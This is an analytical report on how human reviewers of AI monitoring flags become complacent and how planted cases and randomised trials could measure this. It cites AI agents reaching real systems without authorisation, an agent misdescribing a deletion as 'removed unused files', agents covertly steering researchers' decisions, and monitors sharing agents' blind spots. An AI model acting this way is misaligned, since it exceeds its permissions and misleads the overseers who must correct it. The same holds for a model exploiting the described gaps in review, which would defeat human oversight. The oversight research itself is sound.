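| Flag precision | From about one correct prompt in five (Kunar) to an aid that was right on 94% of events (Skitka) | Probably low before filtering, and unpublished for the flags that people read | Uncertain: visible errors can prompt more checking or quick dismissal | Manzey and colleagues for more checking, research on alarms for dismissal |
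| Rarity of violations | 10% to 50% of images in several experiments | Sometimes a few serious cases in millions of transcripts | Less, mainly outside the flagged passage | Wolfe's experiments on rare targets |
| Workload and quotas | Several tasks at once in simulators, one case at a time elsewhere | Long queues of posts, or a few very long transcripts | Less when tasks compete for attention | Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh |
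| Feedback on errors | Some participants saw the aid fail | Wrong dismissals mostly stay hidden | Less | Manzey and colleagues |
| Raw item or summary | The image itself, or evidence one click away | Often an AI summary first | Less | Warren and colleagues |
| Disputed truth | Usually one correct answer | Judgments about rules and intentions | Unclear | Beck and colleagues |
| Written reasons | Mostly boxes, scores and alarms | Often a fluent explanation | Less, unless the explanation looks flawed | Warren and colleagues |
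| Errors shared with the monitored model | Rarely relevant | The monitor may be the same model as the agent | Less when the verdict is wrong | No experiment on people |

### When most flags are false

AI developers have not published what share of the flags that reach their human reviewers are correct, but the share is probably low before filtering. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a misuse monitor at Anthropic in which the AI model Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful and the stronger classifier were always right, about 7% of these flags would be correct. If one in 100 were harmful, the figure would be 44%. Claude also gives each conversation a priority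 score for human review, so reviewers who start with the highest scores should see a larger share of real violations.

Serious incidents can be much rarer in AI monitoring than in the settings studied. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' real systems during security tests. To look for more, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A filter that wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a million would have produced about 480 false alarms along with the four real incidents.

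At 50 transcripts a week, human review of 9.2 million transcripts would take about 3,500 years, so some filtering is unavoidable. Filtering should also reduce the rare-target effect for flagged violations, though not for other problems in the same transcripts.

If most flags are false, reviewers may dismiss them too quickly instead of agreeing with them too readily, much as operators stop responding to alarms that keep proving false. Reviewers of AI agents may also lean toward dismissing flags because confirming one starts an investigation and may interrupt a colleague's work, while dismissing it closes the case.

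People do not always learn to ignore a source that is usually wrong. In Kunar's experiments, only about one box in five marked a cancer, yet students who saw the boxes from the start raised more false alarms than those who could choose whether to see them. The students had no backlog, and agreeing with a box took no more effort than rejecting it, so their behavior is a poor guide to that of a reviewer who must write an incident report after confirming a flag.

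Hasty dismissal is easy to overlook because the usual measures of automation bias count how often people agree with wrong verdicts. Suppose a queue contains 1,000 flags, 150 of them correct. A reviewer dismisses 600 at random without opening them and judges the other 400 correctly. The reviewer confirms 60 violations, makes no commission errors and is right in 91% of cases. The reviewer therefore appears accurate and independent of the AI, despite missing 90 of the 150 violations.

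Both problems could occur in one queue if each flag comes with a severity or priority score. Reviewers might accept high-scoring flags without much checking and dismiss low-scoring ones just as quickly. An average across the queue could then look reasonable even though reviewers had searched very little.

### Time pressure and missing feedback

People in simulators missed failures mainly when other tasks competed for their attention, so moderators who work through a single queue may be at somewhat less risk. The risk may be higher for researchers who review transcripts between other duties, and for moderators who have to choose between finishing a search and meeting a quota.

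If one full-time reviewer handled fifty transcripts a week, each could get about 48 minutes. That would be plenty of time to review a social media post, but an agent's transcript can be as long as a book, so the reviewer still has to choose what to read.

Deadlines can influence whether reviewers wrongly dismiss alerts or wrongly act on them. Under OpenAI's process, as Pistillo and colleagues describe it, staff who receive an alert must either establish quickly that it is a false positive or pause the agent within 30 minutes. Pausing is the default for any alert they cannot clear in time, which should discourage hasty dismissal. But a reviewer who knows that a pause will disrupt a colleague's experiment also has a reason to accept the first innocent explanation.

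Reviewers also get uneven feedback. As with alarms, they are more likely to learn about false flags than about real problems they dismissed, which gives them increasing reason to dismiss flags. Feedback is more balanced in content moderation, where appeals can expose wrongful removals and new user reports can expose harmful posts that moderators left up.

Anthropic's security incidents show how long a miss can go unnoticed. The company disclosed three of the four in July 2026, after an AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth had happened in January, but the search missed a set of relevant transcripts that included it. Anthropic found the set in August while assembling files to share with METR, not through its review process. Nobody had dismissed a flag, because the search never flagged those transcripts.

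Reviewers who seldom learn about their wrong dismissals would not develop the lasting caution that the Berlin students showed after seeing the aid fail. The four security incidents at least gave Anthropic's staff an example of an AI-run search that had left something out.

### A summary in place of the transcript

Radiologists see computer prompts on the scan itself, and students in the Berlin simulator could open each reading with a click. But people who review AI agents often begin with a summary. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe interactions of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the fragments of words that language models process). A text of 200,000 tokens has about 150,000 words and would take a person more than ten hours to read. Reading 50 such texts would take 13 people a working week.

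The system that Sumers and colleagues described in February 2025 monitored a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. It summarized each interaction in a few hundred tokens, then combined the summaries, usually for a single user, into a report on the overall pattern of use. The report included a harm rating and cited representative interactions. Reviewers read the report first and opened the cited interactions, along with a random sample of others, only if they agreed that it suggested a violation.

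The random sample is a useful safeguard because it makes reviewers look at material the AI did not choose. But reviewers drew a sample only for users they already suspected. If a report made a harmful user's activity look innocent, reviewers following the procedure had no reason to open the interactions that would have shown otherwise.

Sumers and colleagues then used the reviewers' judgments to measure the accuracy of the harm ratings, so omissions in the reports could make the ratings look better than they were. Suppose 20 users are breaking the rules, and the reports reveal this for 15 of them. Reviewers open the interactions of those 15 and confirm the violations. They clear the other five based on the reports, so the AI is counted as correct for not flagging them. The AI appears to have caught all the violations when it caught 75%.

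Anthropic staff compared summaries of individual interactions with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to determine whether there was harm. The summaries came from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current models probably write better ones. But a 2% rate of incomplete summaries could be a serious problem if the omissions were concentrated in harmful interactions. The check covered only the first layer of summaries, and Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the reports on overall use is harder to measure.

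Summaries can also help reviewers find problems they might miss if they read only a few raw interactions. Asking an AI to click a button on a website looks harmless, but hundreds of similar requests may reveal a click farm that defrauds advertisers. The summariser also flagged attempts to buy materials for explosives, which its list of potential harms had not explicitly covered.

Whether summaries reduce independent search probably depends on how easily reviewers can get to the original, since fact-checkers used documents one click away more readily than links to external websites. In a transcript viewer, linking each summary sentence to the relevant lines would make those lines easy to check but wouldn't help reviewers find what the summary left out.

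Reviewers sometimes need evidence that even the complete transcript doesn't contain. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Someone reading only the transcripts might reasonably have concluded that nothing outside the test was at risk. To find out otherwise, they would have had to check network records or ask the people who built the test. Most experiments give participants access to all the evidence, so they reveal little about whether a verdict discourages people from making such enquiries.

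### Disputed cases and persuasive reasons

No test can settle whether a joke is harassment the way a biopsy can establish whether a mass is cancer. Agent transcripts raise similar questions. Even after Anthropic knew that Claude had reached real systems, it had to judge how much a model was at fault for acting on a false statement about where it was.

Reviewers could search either less or more when a case is disputed. If more reading is unlikely to settle the question, they have less reason to continue and may rely on the verdict. But people who feel unsure may look for more context, such as earlier messages between the same users. The study of emissions figures found no clear sign of either response. People missed most of the errors that depended on a definition, and they did not spend noticeably more or less time on wrong figures.

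Complacency is also harder to measure when people dispute the correct verdict. If two careful moderators would disagree about a post, a reviewer who follows the monitor has not necessarily made a mistake. A platform could ask several people to judge each item without seeing the monitor's verdict and treat the majority view as correct, but this would count a thoughtful minority view as an error. If those people saw the monitor's reasoning first, they might repeat its mistakes, and reviewers who made the same mistakes would be scored as correct.

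Most of the simulator and radiology studies used an alarm, a box or a score, whereas a language model can also explain its verdict. The monitor that Zhang and colleagues describe explains its assessment in one sentence. A short reason such as "asked for help entering a company's network" gives the reviewer something to check, but it may also make checking seem unnecessary, as explanations sometimes did in the experiment by Warren and colleagues.

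Experts may not be much harder to persuade. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which Anthropic researchers secretly assigned each AI agent to favour one option in a decision about research. People chose that option 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues do not report how often people would have chosen it without the agent's influence, so this figure alone does not show how much the agents changed people's minds. The agents were also assigned to persuade, whereas a monitor is normally meant to be accurate. However, a monitor that has misunderstood a transcript can still write a convincing explanation.

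### When the monitor and the agent make the same mistake

Unlike a mammogram, an agent's transcript often includes the agent's explanation of its own actions, which can mislead a monitor as well as a person. Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they check. The risk seems greatest when the same model acts as both agent and monitor, as in Zhang and colleagues' system, although that system looks for misuse by customers, not misconduct by the model. Zhang and colleagues point out that an advantage of using the same model is that the assessments improve whenever the model does.

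An agent may delete a folder in the mistaken belief that nobody uses it, then write "removed unused files". If the monitor makes the same assumption, its summary will repeat the agent's description. A reviewer who reads both might take them as independent confirmation that the files were unused.

Shared errors probably don't reduce search in every case. When the verdict is wrong, they remove the contradictions that might prompt a reviewer to look more closely, as some of the Berlin students did. In the folder example, the only contradiction might be in the access records, which show that a colleague had opened a file in the folder the day before. A reviewer who relied on the two matching descriptions would have no particular reason to check those records.

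How often this happens is unknown, because none of the experiments on people compared monitors that shared the agent's errors with monitors that did not. Using a monitor model from a different developer might reduce the number of shared errors, but some would remain if both models had learned the same misconceptions from similar training data.

### Do the findings carry over?

People using automated aids have searched less or looked in different places in tasks as dissimilar as prescribing drugs and reviewing code. Code review is especially close to transcript review, because in both, people look for problems in a long technical text with an AI's comments beside it. So it is plausible that an AI's verdict would also draw reviewers' attention away from the rest of a transcript.

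The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. A loss of 32 percentage points, as in the British mammography experiment, is possible only if people find at least 32% of the problems without help. Someone with an hour to spend on a 200,000-token transcript could read about a tenth of it. If a second problem was equally likely to be anywhere, an unaided person reading passages at random would find it about 10% of the time, so an AI verdict could lower that rate by about 10 percentage points at most. A skilled reader would choose better passages and find the problem more often, so the possible loss would be larger. For a short post, which people can read in full, the loss could be as large as in mammography.

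Expertise also gives some reason to expect smaller effects. AI control researchers study how models fail, so they may be more suspicious of a reassuring summary than a student in a simulator would be. But experience only partly protected pilots and radiologists, and a researcher who knows that AI models can fail may still not know that a particular summary has left something out.

Reviewers' daily experience of false flags is a stronger argument that the findings don't transfer. People in the simulators became complacent with aids that were nearly always right, whereas a reviewer in a low-precision queue sees the monitor make mistakes all day. In the Berlin experiments, though, people learned only about the kind of failure they had experienced. If reviewers learn the same way, they will learn from false flags to question what the monitor flags, but will still assume that the rest of the transcript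 is clean.

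## Testing reviewers with planted cases of known truth

A company can't tell from its ordinary records whether its reviewers assume that the rest of a flagged transcript is clean, because those records don't identify the second problems that reviewers missed. Appeals and later incidents expose some mistakes, but probably not a representative sample. A second person could re-examine closed cases, but if only one flagged transcript in 200 contains a second problem, 1,000 cases would include about five. The second person might miss those too, particularly after reading the same verdict as the first reviewer.

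A planted case is an item that the company places in the queue to test the reviewer. The company already knows what the item contains and what the AI's verdict leaves out or gets wrong, so it can count the reviewer's errors directly. It can also include far more wrong verdicts than anyone could identify in the live queue. Airports and medical laboratories have used versions of this method for decades, with mixed results.

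### Fictitious weapons on airport X-rays

Real bombs are so rare in hand luggage that an airport could wait years to learn whether a screener would notice one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software typically does this to 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether the software added it. If so, the screener examines the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) reports that screeners who fail to respond in time see a message about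 the image they missed.

Buser and colleagues tested whether a screener's score reflects the ability to find real weapons. They analysed 1.2 million projected images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport, along with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more projected images were more likely to find the real items. But screeners overall found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected images. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing screeners than for estimating how many weapons would get through.

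In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had trouble collecting the scores. In *Aviation Security*, his testimony to the Senate for the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Grover (2016) said that nearly 14% of airports had reported no projection data in 2013. Some new X-ray machines had run for long periods with projection switched off because of software problems, and some older ones could not upload results automatically. The TSA later improved its reporting, but concluded in 2017 that the scores did little to help it design training, because the software inserts the threats at random. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* page on its 2016 recommendations, the TSA still thought the system kept screeners vigilant.

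Covert tests had a different weakness, which was that screeners could sometimes tell they were being tested. Grover reported that a contractor repeated the TSA's local tests at 40 airports and found that screeners did worse than the local results had suggested. Early evidence suggested that the local tests had not been kept secret. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) found a similar gap in a redesigned programme. Across about 15,600 tests, screeners at passenger checkpoints caught fewer items when the testers came from headquarters than when they worked locally. At one airport, the official in charge of testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said that staff often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag.

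### Known samples in laboratories

US medical laboratories take a more open kind of test. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart H--Participation in Proficiency Testing for Laboratories* requires them to enrol in an approved programme and test its samples in the same way as patients' specimens. Only the programme knows the correct results. According to the rules in *Proficiency Testing Attestation*, the staff who normally do the work must process the samples with the regular patient workload, using routine methods. The analyst and the laboratory's director must then sign a statement that this happened, and the Code of Federal Regulations requires the laboratory to keep it for at least two years.

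However, the laboratory knows which samples are tests. G2 Intelligence's *CMS Divides PT Sanctions into 3 Categories* points out that no outsider supervises the work, so the system largely relies on honesty. A laboratory that deliberately sends its test samples to another laboratory risks losing its certification. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* (2025) describes subtler problems with open tests. A laboratory may analyse a test sample several times and report the average, when it would analyse a real sample only once. Anecdotal evidence suggests that some laboratories suspend other work to concentrate on the test.

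Such a test measures what people can do when they try, whereas complacency is about how carefully they work on an ordinary day. A moderator who knew that a post was part of a test might read the whole thread when they normally wouldn't. Forensic scientists have the same concern, and *Blind testing in firearms* (2022) warns that open tests may inflate accuracy. The Houston Forensic Science Center therefore also runs blind tests, described in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019). Its staff create samples that mimic real casework and submit them through the normal process, in fields from toxicology to fingerprints.

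### Apollo's proposed measure

Apollo Research wants AI developers to adopt a similar test. Pistillo and colleagues cite airports and laboratories as precedents for planting flaws throughout the activity of a company's AI agents, such as a code change with a backdoor (a hidden way into the system). The company would then report the share of planted flaws that both its AI monitors and its people missed. A regulator most needs to know this share because it would show how often a problem gets past both.

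The total does not show how well the reviewers did, because it combines their misses with those of the monitors. If monitors and filters drop a share m of the planted flaws, and reviewers miss a share h of those that reach them, then

total share missed = m + (1 − m)h

Two companies can have the same total with very different reviewers.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws planted | 100 | 100 |
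| Flaws that monitors or filters drop | 20 | 10 |
| Flaws that reach reviewers | 80 | 90 |
| Flaws that reviewers miss | 8 (10%) | 18 (20%) |
| Total missed | 28 | 28 |

Reporting each stage separately would solve this problem, but testing the reviewers might take many planted flaws. If 35 of every 100 reached a person, as in the earlier example of a leaky filter, the company would have to plant about 143 to show reviewers 50. It could plant fewer if it placed some cases directly in the human queue, each with a flag and a verdict.

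Even a separate figure for reviewers would not show complacency, since Company B's reviewers might miss just as many flaws with the verdict hidden.

Pistillo and colleagues also suggest planting flawed proposals from AI agents for decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to deploy a model, and measuring the share that people override. This comes closer to testing automation bias, because everyone sees a wrong recommendation. But people might approve a flawed proposal either because they deferred to the AI or because they would have made the same mistake themselves.

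### Which cases to plant

A reviewer who is good at catching one kind of wrong verdict may miss another, so the company needs at least three kinds of planted case. The earlier leaked-password example can illustrate all three.

| Planted case | Example | Right response | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| False flag | The verdict reports a leaked password, but the password is a dummy | Dismiss the flag | Commission error |
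| True flag with an unnamed second problem | The password is real, and the agent also switched off a security check | Confirm the flag and report the second problem | Omission error |
| True violation rated too low | The password opens a live customer database, but the verdict gives a severity of 3 instead of 9 | Confirm the flag and raise the severity | Commission error |

A reviewer who dismisses everything would pass a test made up only of false flags. The other two kinds of planted case contain real violations, so they would expose that reviewer as well as one who trusts the verdict too much. The company should count the two mistakes separately, because a reviewer who dismisses a real leak needs different help from one who confirms it but accepts the wrong severity.

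The wrong verdicts should resemble the monitor's real mistakes. To produce them, the company can insert problems into old transcripts, run the monitor and its summariser on them, and keep the cases they get wrong. Verdicts that staff write by hand may contain errors the monitor would never make. The company also has to check the rest of each transcript carefully. If a supposedly harmless transcript contains a real problem, a reviewer who finds it would appear to have failed the test.

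Planted cases work best when the truth is clear, as with a post that links to a known scam. Good results on such cases would be weak evidence of how much reviewers defer to the AI's verdict in disputed ones.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose reviewers handle 50 planted cases without a miss. Their true miss rate could still be well above zero, because people who miss a few per cent of cases will sometimes get 50 right in a row. If p is the true miss rate, the probability of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p at 95% confidence:

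p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 cases, the limit is about 6%. A quick approximation is 3/n.

| Planted cases, none missed | Upper limit for the true miss rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The first row shows the minimum number of samples a year in a US programme for bacteriology laboratories. Under eCFR's *Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty*, the programme must include at least three rounds of five samples each year.

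The limit applies only to the kind of case tested. If the 50 cases are divided among the three kinds, each kind has about 17, and even if reviewers catch every case of one kind, their true miss rate for that kind could still be as high as about 16%. If reviewers miss five of 50 cases, the observed miss rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%.

Judging individuals takes many more cases. If ten reviewers share 50 cases, each sees five, and someone who misses one case in five has about a 33% chance of getting all five right. Buser and colleagues found that reaching a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, took about 100 projected images per screener. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory training. Reaching 0.8 took 159 images per screener in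 the first half-year of their data but 324 in the last, when most screeners' scores were too high to tell them apart easily.

A moderation platform could collect that many results quickly because its reviewers handle many short items. A team that reads 50 transcripts a week, with one in ten planted, would need ten weeks to complete 50 planted cases and more than a year for 299.

### When reviewers recognise the test

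All these calculations depend on reviewers treating a planted case like any other. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that planted flaws probably make detection look better than it is, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

Airport screeners can often tell that a projected weapon looks odd. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged about a third of them unrealistic, either because the software had positioned the weapon strangely or because no terrorist would hide it there. One example was a gun on top of a small purse. They judged 65% of images unrealistic when the software placed the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it placed the weapon in a bag.

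The equivalent mistake in transcript review would be to invent a short session with one obvious crime in it. Reviewers would be less likely to recognise a planted case made by slightly changing a long, real transcript. They might still notice that the project has no history or that the dates don't match, so the company should first ask experienced staff to sort planted cases from real ones, and improve the planted cases if the staff do better than chance.

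Secrecy also depends on who runs the test. In GAO's account, TSA headquarters testers told the airport's security director about a test only shortly before it began, tested several checkpoints at once, and left after the first round because word spreads among staff. A company could have people outside the review team choose the cases, place them in several reviewers' queues at once, and retire them after use. Reviewers can know that the company plants cases without knowing which ones.

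Immediate feedback makes this harder because it shows reviewers what planted cases look like and probably makes them more careful, as seeing the aid fail did in the Berlin simulator. The added care is a good reason to give feedback eventually, but a company that wants to know how its reviewers currently work should measure them first. Feedback can also falsely reassure reviewers. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only through projection may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no projected item.

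### Difficulty and the rate of violations

Planted cases may be easier than real ones even if no reviewer recognises them as planted, because people tend to plant problems they already know how to find. To correct for this, test designers can copy violations that reviewers missed in the past, or vary the difficulty. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (2026) describes varied difficulty as essential for distinguishing the best performers from the worst. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

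Replacing easy planted cases with harder ones helps a company compare reviewers, but it can make the overall miss rate misleading. If the company keeps only the cases that many people miss, its reviewers will look worse than they are on typical violations. To estimate the real miss rate, it needs planted cases as difficult as those in the live queue, but it seldom knows how difficult the violations it missed were.

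Planting violations also makes them more common, which should weaken the rare-target effect and lead reviewers to search more than they normally would. If the company adds 50 planted violations to 1,000 flags that include 150 real ones, the share of violations rises from 15% to 19%, which probably makes little difference.

The effect is much larger for second problems. If five of the 1,000 flagged transcripts contain a second problem, adding 50 planted cases raises the rate from one in 200 to about one in 19. Reviewers might start searching the whole transcript, and the company would conclude that they always search it. Adding five per 1,000 would roughly double the rate, but the company would then need 10,000 flags to test 50 cases.

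The alternative is to plant cases permanently, as airports do. Reviewers would then always work at the higher rate, so the test would measure their normal performance. This would probably also make them more careful, at least about the kinds of failure the company plants.

### Protecting reviewers and preventing real action

Some violations are too disturbing to plant freely, because moderators who already see violent videos at work should not have to watch extra ones for a test. A platform can avoid much of this exposure by planting spam, scams or other mild violations, though reviewers may search differently when the material is upsetting. It can test how reviewers handle false flags by attaching a wrong "graphic violence" label to a harmless video. For severe violations, it can have a few specialists re-examine real cases that reviewers have already closed, without showing the specialists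 the original verdicts. This spares ordinary reviewers extra exposure, but the specialists still have to see the material, so the sample should be small.

Scores can also harm reviewers if managers punish them for a few misses that could be due to chance. According to Buser and colleagues, some airports reward or penalise screeners for their projection scores. A similar policy would give reviewers a strong reason to look for signs of a test instead of signs of a violation.

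A planted case can also set off a real response. A reviewer who confirms a false flag might ban an innocent user, and one who confirms a planted backdoor might halt a colleague's experiment. Airports avoid this by revealing the fictitious weapon before anyone searches the bag. A monitoring pipeline could record the reviewer's decision without carrying it out. Planted posts should appear only in the review queue, where the public can't see them, and the company should exclude planted cases from the data it uses to train or evaluate its monitor.

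Blocking the final decision is not enough if reviewers investigate first, for example by checking network records or asking the agent's owner what happened. If the records contain no trace of the planted event, only careless reviewers will fail to realise that the case is a test. The company could create matching records in a copy of the system and brief the owner in advance, but the test becomes harder to keep secret as more people know about it.

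The worst outcome would be for reviewers to dismiss a real attack as another test. Reviewers should have to treat every case as real, and someone with access to the list of planted cases should be on call in any emergency. That person can stop an unnecessary response to a planted case and confirm that a real case is not a test.

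## A randomised trial of showing or hiding the verdict

Planted cases show what reviewers miss, but not whether the AI's verdict caused the misses. A randomised trial can determine this by showing or hiding the verdict at random, then comparing reviewers' errors on the same items with and without it.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial on real bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided whether arrested people had to pay cash bail, and a risk-scoring tool recommended either bail or release without payment. The judge saw the recommendation in 948 randomly chosen cases and worked without it in 943 others. The researchers still recorded what the tool would have recommended in those 943 cases.

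The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge could see it and 69.9% when it was hidden. Seeing the recommendation therefore changed some decisions, but it did not make them more accurate as predictions of who would miss a court date or commit a new crime if released without bail. Measuring agreement alone would have shown that the tool had an effect, but not whether it improved decisions.

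### Four ways to show a case

A trial for a monitoring pipeline could compare four displays, or arms.

| Arm | What the reviewer sees first | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict hidden | The post or transcript alone | The reviewer decides |
| Concurrent display | The item with the full verdict | The reviewer decides |
| Delayed display | The item alone | The reviewer records a judgment, sees the verdict and may revise |
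| Evidence without a verdict | The item, with the lines that triggered the flag marked | The reviewer decides |

The main comparison is between concurrent display and the hidden verdict, and the evidence-only arm helps explain any difference. If reviewers make as many extra errors with only the marked lines as with the full verdict, the marks are probably drawing attention away from the rest of the item. If they make extra errors only with the full verdict, the label, score or explanation is the more likely cause.

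Reviewers in the delayed arm judge each item twice, before and after seeing the verdict. The final judgment shows how well the display works, and the first shows how people search when they know help is coming. If first judgments in the delayed arm are worse than judgments in the hidden arm, reviewers are relying on the verdict before they have seen it, as some eye-tracking research on mammograms suggests.

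Each arm needs items with correct verdicts and items with incorrect ones, mostly planted cases where the right answer is already known. The company should decide in advance what counts as an error for each kind of case. All four arms should use the same items but different reviewers, so that harder cases in one arm are not mistaken for an effect of the display.

Reviewers in the hidden arm still know that the monitor flagged each item, because the queue contains only flagged items. The trial would therefore measure the effect of the verdict's content, not of the flag. To hide the flag as well, the company would have to mix in unflagged items and tell reviewers it had done so.

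### Weighing the harm against the help

The main estimate of harm is

H = error rate on wrong-verdict items with the verdict shown − error rate on the same items with it hidden

Verdicts also help when they are right, and the trial can estimate this gain from the other items:

G = error rate on right-verdict items with the verdict hidden − error rate on the same items with it shown

If w is the share of verdicts that are wrong in the live queue, then showing the verdict changes the number of errors per item by

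wH − (1 − w)G

Suppose showing the verdict raises the error rate from 20% to 30% when the verdict is wrong and lowers it from 8% to 5% when the verdict is right. Then H is 10 percentage points and G is 3.

| Share of verdicts that are wrong | Errors added per 1,000 items | Errors avoided per 1,000 items | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 29 | 27 fewer errors |
| 10% | 10 | 27 | 17 fewer errors |
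| 30% | 30 | 21 | 9 more errors |
| 85% | 85 | 5 | About 80 more errors |

The benefit and harm of showing the verdict cancel out when w is G / (G + H), or about 23% in this example. The last row corresponds to a plain "violation" label in a queue with 15% precision. That row probably overstates the harm, because reviewers who saw so many wrong labels would learn to distrust them, and H would shrink. For the same reason, a trial with far more wrong verdicts than the live queue may underestimate how much reviewers normally rely on the monitor.

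Counting errors also treats them all as equally serious. At a wrong-verdict rate of 2%, the display adds two errors and avoids about 29. It would still do more harm than good if each added error were more than about 15 times as damaging as each avoided one. That is possible if the added errors are missed security breaches and the avoided ones are wasted investigations. The calculation should also include any time the display saves.

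A company can also learn something about harm from live cases without ever fully discovering their true status. The judge in Dane County could not find out how people who had to pay bail would have behaved without that condition, and a company rarely finds out whether a dismissed flag was real. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that random assignment can still reveal the difference between two error rates when neither is known.

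Suppose a company randomly hides the monitor's verdict for half of the 20,000 flags in its review queue, then investigates every flag that reviewers confirm. It finds 1,350 real violations among the confirmed flags when the verdict was hidden and 1,200 when it was shown. Because the split was random, each half should contain about the same number of violations, so reviewers missed about 150 more when they saw the verdict. The company can estimate this difference without knowing how many violations reviewers missed in total. If it also recorded the hidden verdicts, it could repeat the calculation for cases that the monitor rated as minor. Any extra serious violations that reviewers missed in that group when they saw the verdict would be cases where the verdict was wrong.

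### Measuring search in text

An eye tracker can record where a radiologist looks on a mammogram, but it is less suited to a transcript, which may run to hundreds of pages, most of which never appear on the screen. The viewing software can instead record much of a reviewer's search, and four measures seem most useful.

The share opened is the proportion of the item that the reviewer displayed. If each step of an agent's work starts collapsed, the software can count how many steps the reviewer expanded. For a social media post, it can record whether the reviewer opened the thread, followed the link or played the whole video. The measure needs a minimum time per passage so that scrolling past 40 pages in five seconds does not count.

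Time on unhighlighted parts is how long the passages outside the verdict's highlights were on screen. Reviewers in the hidden arm see no highlights, so the software can exclude the lines that the monitor would have highlighted. The comparison then covers the same passages in both arms.

Tool outputs are the text that commands and other software return to the agent. A reviewer who reads only the agent's messages has read the least reliable part of the transcript, because the agent's own account may be wrong. For each planted case, the researchers can list the outputs that a reviewer would need to reach the right answer, then count how many the reviewer opened. The Berlin laboratory used this method with its simulated life-support system.

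Finally, researchers can plant second problems in places the verdict doesn't mention and count how many reviewers find. This count partly measures accuracy, since a reviewer may read the relevant line and see nothing wrong with it. But reviewers can't raise it by opening passages without reading them, as they could with a record of clicks.

Total time is a much weaker measure, since highlights can change where reviewers look without changing how long they take. It also depends on how fast people read, how hard the item is and how much practice they have had. In Beck and colleagues' study of greenhouse gas figures, people spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the rest. Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy (below 0.04). But when the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other differences, people who took longer accepted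 fewer wrong figures and rejected more correct ones. Some of the extra time may therefore have reflected uncertainty rather than careful checking.

### Testing whether reduced search causes the errors

A trial might find that reviewers who see the verdict search less and make more errors. This would not show that searching less caused the errors, because seeing the verdict could separately lead reviewers to believe a wrong answer and to finish sooner. If so, making them search more would prevent few of the errors.

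Comparing thorough reviewers with hasty ones does not isolate the effect of searching, because thorough reviewers may also be more skilled. The trial randomised only who saw the verdict.

The company can fix this with a second random assignment. In half of the cases in each arm, reviewers must open a set of tool outputs before they can submit a decision. The set should include the output that reveals the error along with several irrelevant ones, so that the requirement does not give away the answer. Invented results might look like this:

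| Error rate on wrong-verdict items | Verdict hidden | Verdict shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers search as they like | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Reviewers must open the outputs | 18% | 21% | 3 points |

Here the requirement cuts the difference from ten percentage points to three, which would be good evidence that reviewers made most of the extra errors because they had not opened the outputs. If the difference had stayed at ten points, the more likely explanations would be that reviewers had anchored on the verdict or had looked at the evidence without taking it in.

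Reviewers may click through the required outputs without reading them, which would make search look less important than it is. The researchers could check for this by asking reviewers what a particular output contained, as the Berlin researchers did after the wrong diagnosis. These questions should come at the end of the trial, because reviewers who expect them will read more carefully.

This second test compares two differences, each with its own uncertainty. Detecting a drop in the harm from ten points to zero as reliably as the main effect therefore requires about twice as many judgments in each of the four groups.

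### How many reviewers the trial needs

Researchers usually choose a sample large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size, which they call 80% power. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of independent judgments needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. To detect a rise from 20% to 30%, the trial needs

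n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290

wrong-verdict judgments in each arm. A rise of half that size, from 20% to 25%, takes about 1,090.

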